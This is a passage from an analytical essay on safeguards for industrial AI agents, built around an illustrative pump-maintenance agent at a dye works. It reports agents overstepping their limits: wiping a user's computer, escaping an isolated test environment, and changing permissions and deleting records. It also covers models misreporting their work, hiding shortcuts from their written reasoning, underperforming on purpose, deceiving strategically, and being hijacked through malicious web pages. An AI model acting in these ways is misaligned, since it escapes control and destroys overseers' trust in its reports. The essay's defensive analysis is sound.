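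Missed detections are also harder to discover than false alarms. A crew sent to check a false alarm will find the pipe healthy, but nobody is sent after a miss, so the operator may not learn of the error until the pipe leaks. Until then, the system's record looks better than it is. To measure misses, a company has to inspect some of the places where the system found nothing. Yicai gives no miss rate for the pipeline work and no comparison with human patrols.

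E also wants more test data and a narrower gap between simulation and reality. Li described the same gap in robotics. When a robot trained in simulation moves to a factory, friction and springy sheet metal behave differently than they did in the simulation, and uneven lighting interferes with the robot's vision.

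## Risks of AI agents and the safeguards Wu proposes

Even an agent with an accurate model of the plant needs limits on what it may do. In the March interview, Wu described three groups of risks:

- Agents have no effective way to verify what they learn, so they easily absorb false information and reason from it. Several agents working together may also make conflicting decisions or compete for resources.
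- Agents may exceed their authority and act without human approval. Liability is then very hard to establish, because the cause may lie in the model's training, the tools, a bias in the agent's memory or an ambiguous human instruction.
- Agents can use apps, databases and other tools, so a hacker who takes over an agent can use them too. Agents also see a great deal of private data, which poor management could expose.

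Wu lists his safeguards separately from the risks, but most of them address one. He wants graded permissions to keep agents within their authority. An agent might answer simple queries freely but face strict thresholds for anything that involves money or private data. Agents would start with simple, low-risk tasks and get more authority as they earned trust, much as the industry ministry now plans to promote industrial agents one by one. Wu also wants a record of everything an agent does, including how it reached its decisions, which tools it used and what it changed in its memory, to help establish liability. Common protocols would reduce conflicts between agents, and regulations would define the limits of permission and improve how users consent to the use of their data. Users can also limit agents to proposing plans and make the final decisions themselves.

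This list covers the risk of false information least well. A record of memory changes helps an engineer find out when an agent learned something false but doesn't stop the agent from learning it. The list also has no defence against the break-in itself, because permissions only limit what a hijacked agent can reach.

Soon afterwards, on 8 May, the industry ministry and two other government agencies jointly issued AI agent guidelines that stress safety and control, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026).

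### A maintenance agent in a dye works

The following example is an illustration, not Wu's. A dye works has an agent that looks after its 40 pumps. The agent reads vibration sensors, searches repair records, orders parts and plans repairs. The works sets its permissions in the software that connects it to other systems:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read sensor data and repair records | Free |
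| Order a cheap seal or bearing | Free, up to a weekly limit |
| Take a pump out of service | Agent proposes, shift engineer decides |
| Change an alarm limit or a PLC program | None |

One night, the vibration on pump 12 rises. The agent finds a similar case in the records and proposes a new bearing the next morning. The engineer looks at the sensor readings and the earlier case, then approves the plan. The log records the readings, the agent's searches, the plan, the engineer's name and the lesson the agent stores after the repair.

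If the technician in the earlier case had replaced a seal but ticked "bearing" on the form, the agent would learn the wrong cause and might order bearings for every pump with a worn seal. An engineer could use the memory log to trace the mistake to that form and delete the lesson, but only after noticing that the vibration persisted. The works could reduce this risk by holding back each lesson until sensor readings showed that the repair had worked.

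A scheduling agent might request pump 12 for a rush order at the same hour. A common protocol would let the two agents exchange requests, and the shift engineer would decide which to grant. The repair records also show which technician did each job and how long it took, so the works should get the technicians' consent before the agent uses that data.

Hacking is a realistic danger. The law firm Reed Smith counts nearly 100 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in major agents in the first quarter of 2026. Some let an attacker take over an agent on a user's computer once the user visits a malicious web page. An attacker who hijacked the maintenance agent could read the repair records, order a week's worth of bearings, and send the engineer plausible requests to stop pumps, but could not change an alarm limit.

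### Limits outside the model

OpenAI's decision to scrap the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026) is evidence that Wu was right to worry about AI agents' authority. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

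A model like this might ignore an instruction to ask before stopping a pump, but software can still block the stop command until an engineer approves it. *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom*, a United Nations University blog post, recommends this kind of blocking for high-risk actions because a model may stop following an instruction over a long chain of steps. In the post's example, an agent takes a series of steps that each look reasonable by themselves. It fails to find an old email, so it changes its search script. That causes an error, so it installs missing software, which causes a conflict, and eventually it decides to reinstall the whole system.

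Xu Ke, a professor at Tsinghua University, told a computing conference in October about a student who had asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer and wiped all the data there, according to China Youth Daily. If the agent already had access to that computer, little besides the student's instruction kept it inside the sandbox.

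Stronger isolation can also fail. In July, China News Service reported that OpenAI had admitted that its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Factory networks differ from AI laboratories, but the breakout is a reason not to rely only on the isolation of control systems that Wu called for in June.

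Human approval also has limits. If an agent made 200 proposals in a shift, an engineer who spent two minutes on each would need 6 hours and 40 minutes. A cybersecurity vice-president at Siemens suggested to Science and Technology Daily in November that human oversight should depend on the risk of the task, which would leave more time for the dangerous decisions. The engineer also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a pressure reading taken directly from the standby pump, because the agent might falsely report having tested it.

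### What an audit can rely on

Tool use and memory changes are the easiest to verify of the things Wu wants to record, because the software around the agent can log them directly. Records of an agent's decision-making mostly have to rely on the reasoning the model writes down as it works.

An accident at Google shows how training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

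In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

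If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including about 11 silent ones, there were 126 at the end, including about 46 silent ones. A supervisor who counted only mentions would have seen them fall from about 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving when it was getting worse.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, so its figures are weak evidence of how often a maintenance agent would hide a shortcut. Written reasoning still has some value, since the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts at the start. But a factory usually can't tell how a supplier trained its agent, so it should give the action log more weight than the model's own account.

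Suppose the dye works rated its agent on how few vibration alarms stayed open. The agent could improve its rating by closing alarms without arranging repairs. Its written reasoning might not mention this, but the log would show closed alarms with no parts ordered or technician booked, and the pumps would still be vibrating.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. At the World AI Conference in July, experts discussed agents that secretly changed permissions and deleted records, according to Wenhui Daily. The plant could send each log entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

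A good log makes liability easier to establish because it can reveal an ambiguous instruction, a faulty tool or a false memory. A flaw from training is harder to find because the supplier holds the training records. Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, said at the October conference that an agent cannot bear legal responsibility, so the responsibility must fall on the people, organisations and platforms behind it. The supplier and the factory would still have to settle how to share that responsibility.

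### Trust in a system that keeps changing

Cheng reports that in June Wu wanted production systems that learn, adapt and evolve by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his advice in March to widen an agent's authority gradually, because trust in one version may not be justified for the next. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than its predecessor at asking permission.

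If an agent changes often, the works might never gather enough evidence about any one version to give it more authority. As a rough calculation, suppose an unchanged agent makes 1,000 proposals without a serious error. If the proposals are similar and independent, the works can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 0.3%. (With no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of proposals.) If the agent instead changes every week and makes 50 proposals a week, an error-free week only lets the works be equally confident that the rate is below about 6%.

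That is too pessimistic if the changes are small, since a new version will probably do well at most of what the old one did well. But it can be hard to tell in advance which changes are small. For example, the false lesson about bearings was a single entry in the agent's memory, but it could affect every pump.

Retesting recovers some of the lost evidence. The works could keep 1,000 past faults with known causes and test each new version of the agent on them before deployment. This would catch an agent that could no longer recognise a worn seal. It would not show how the agent handles a fault that has never occurred at the works, or how a pump would have responded to a different repair. The works would also have to keep the test cases out of the agent's memory, or the agent might score well only by recalling the answers. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.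 Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

An agent that stores a lesson after every repair changes each time, so testing every change could take more work than the maintenance itself. The works could instead collect the lessons, test them together once a month and keep the previous version in case of problems. Monthly updates would lose some of the continuous learning that Wu described in June.

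At a conference in November, Fang Binxing, another member of Wu's academy, offered a principle that fits this compromise. According to Guangming Online, he would let AI improve itself and use tools, but not approve its own evolution or expand its own permissions. Under these rules, a factory could still use a system that learns, as long as people approved each update.

Wu seems to accept the need for repeated checks. In July, he told an internet security conference that security firms should review agents during development, monitor them in operation and assess the risks at each iteration, according to Economic Daily. In November, he told Science and Technology Daily that agents pose new problems because they learn and change, unlike conventional apps, whose functions are fairly fixed. He recommended checks beforehand, audits of behaviour during operation and tracing afterwards. He did not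 make clear in either statement whether a changed agent should lose its wider authority until it passes a new test. Without such a rule, the factory would let a changed agent keep that authority based on an earlier version's performance.

### Attackers and deceptive models

Wu's July remarks on hacking also go further than his March interview. He described hostile agents that plan their own attacks, share information, strike from several entry points at once and learn from each attempt. He argued that defenders who only react will always be too slow, so they need to predict and block attacks. He also urged security companies to sell continuous services instead of products. This advice suited his hosts, since the founder of the security firm 360 chairs the conference where Wu spoke, and Wu is its honorary chairman. Continuous services would still make sense for a small dye works without security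 staff.

The March interview, the reports of the June speech, and Wu's July and November statements do not discuss deliberate deception. This differs from hallucination in that the model misleads people because doing so serves its goal. Wu speaks often, so he may have discussed the subject elsewhere.

Others in China have also discussed this issue. Experts at the World AI Conference discussed strategic deception by agents, and Fang explained in November how an agent could come to resist people without being conscious. He said that if an agent's goal outweighs its constraints, it will treat rules and human intervention as obstacles and try to get around them. He attributed much of the problem to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results and can weaken safety constraints.

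Most of Wu's safeguards would still help with a deceptive agent, since permissions and logs of tool use do not depend on its honesty. Gradual authorisation is more vulnerable, because an agent that behaved well only while its authority was small would pass every stage until the last. Even if the agent is honest, a good record of ordering bearings is weak evidence that it can judge when to stop a pump. The works should therefore test each new power separately, for example on a standby pump, before granting it.
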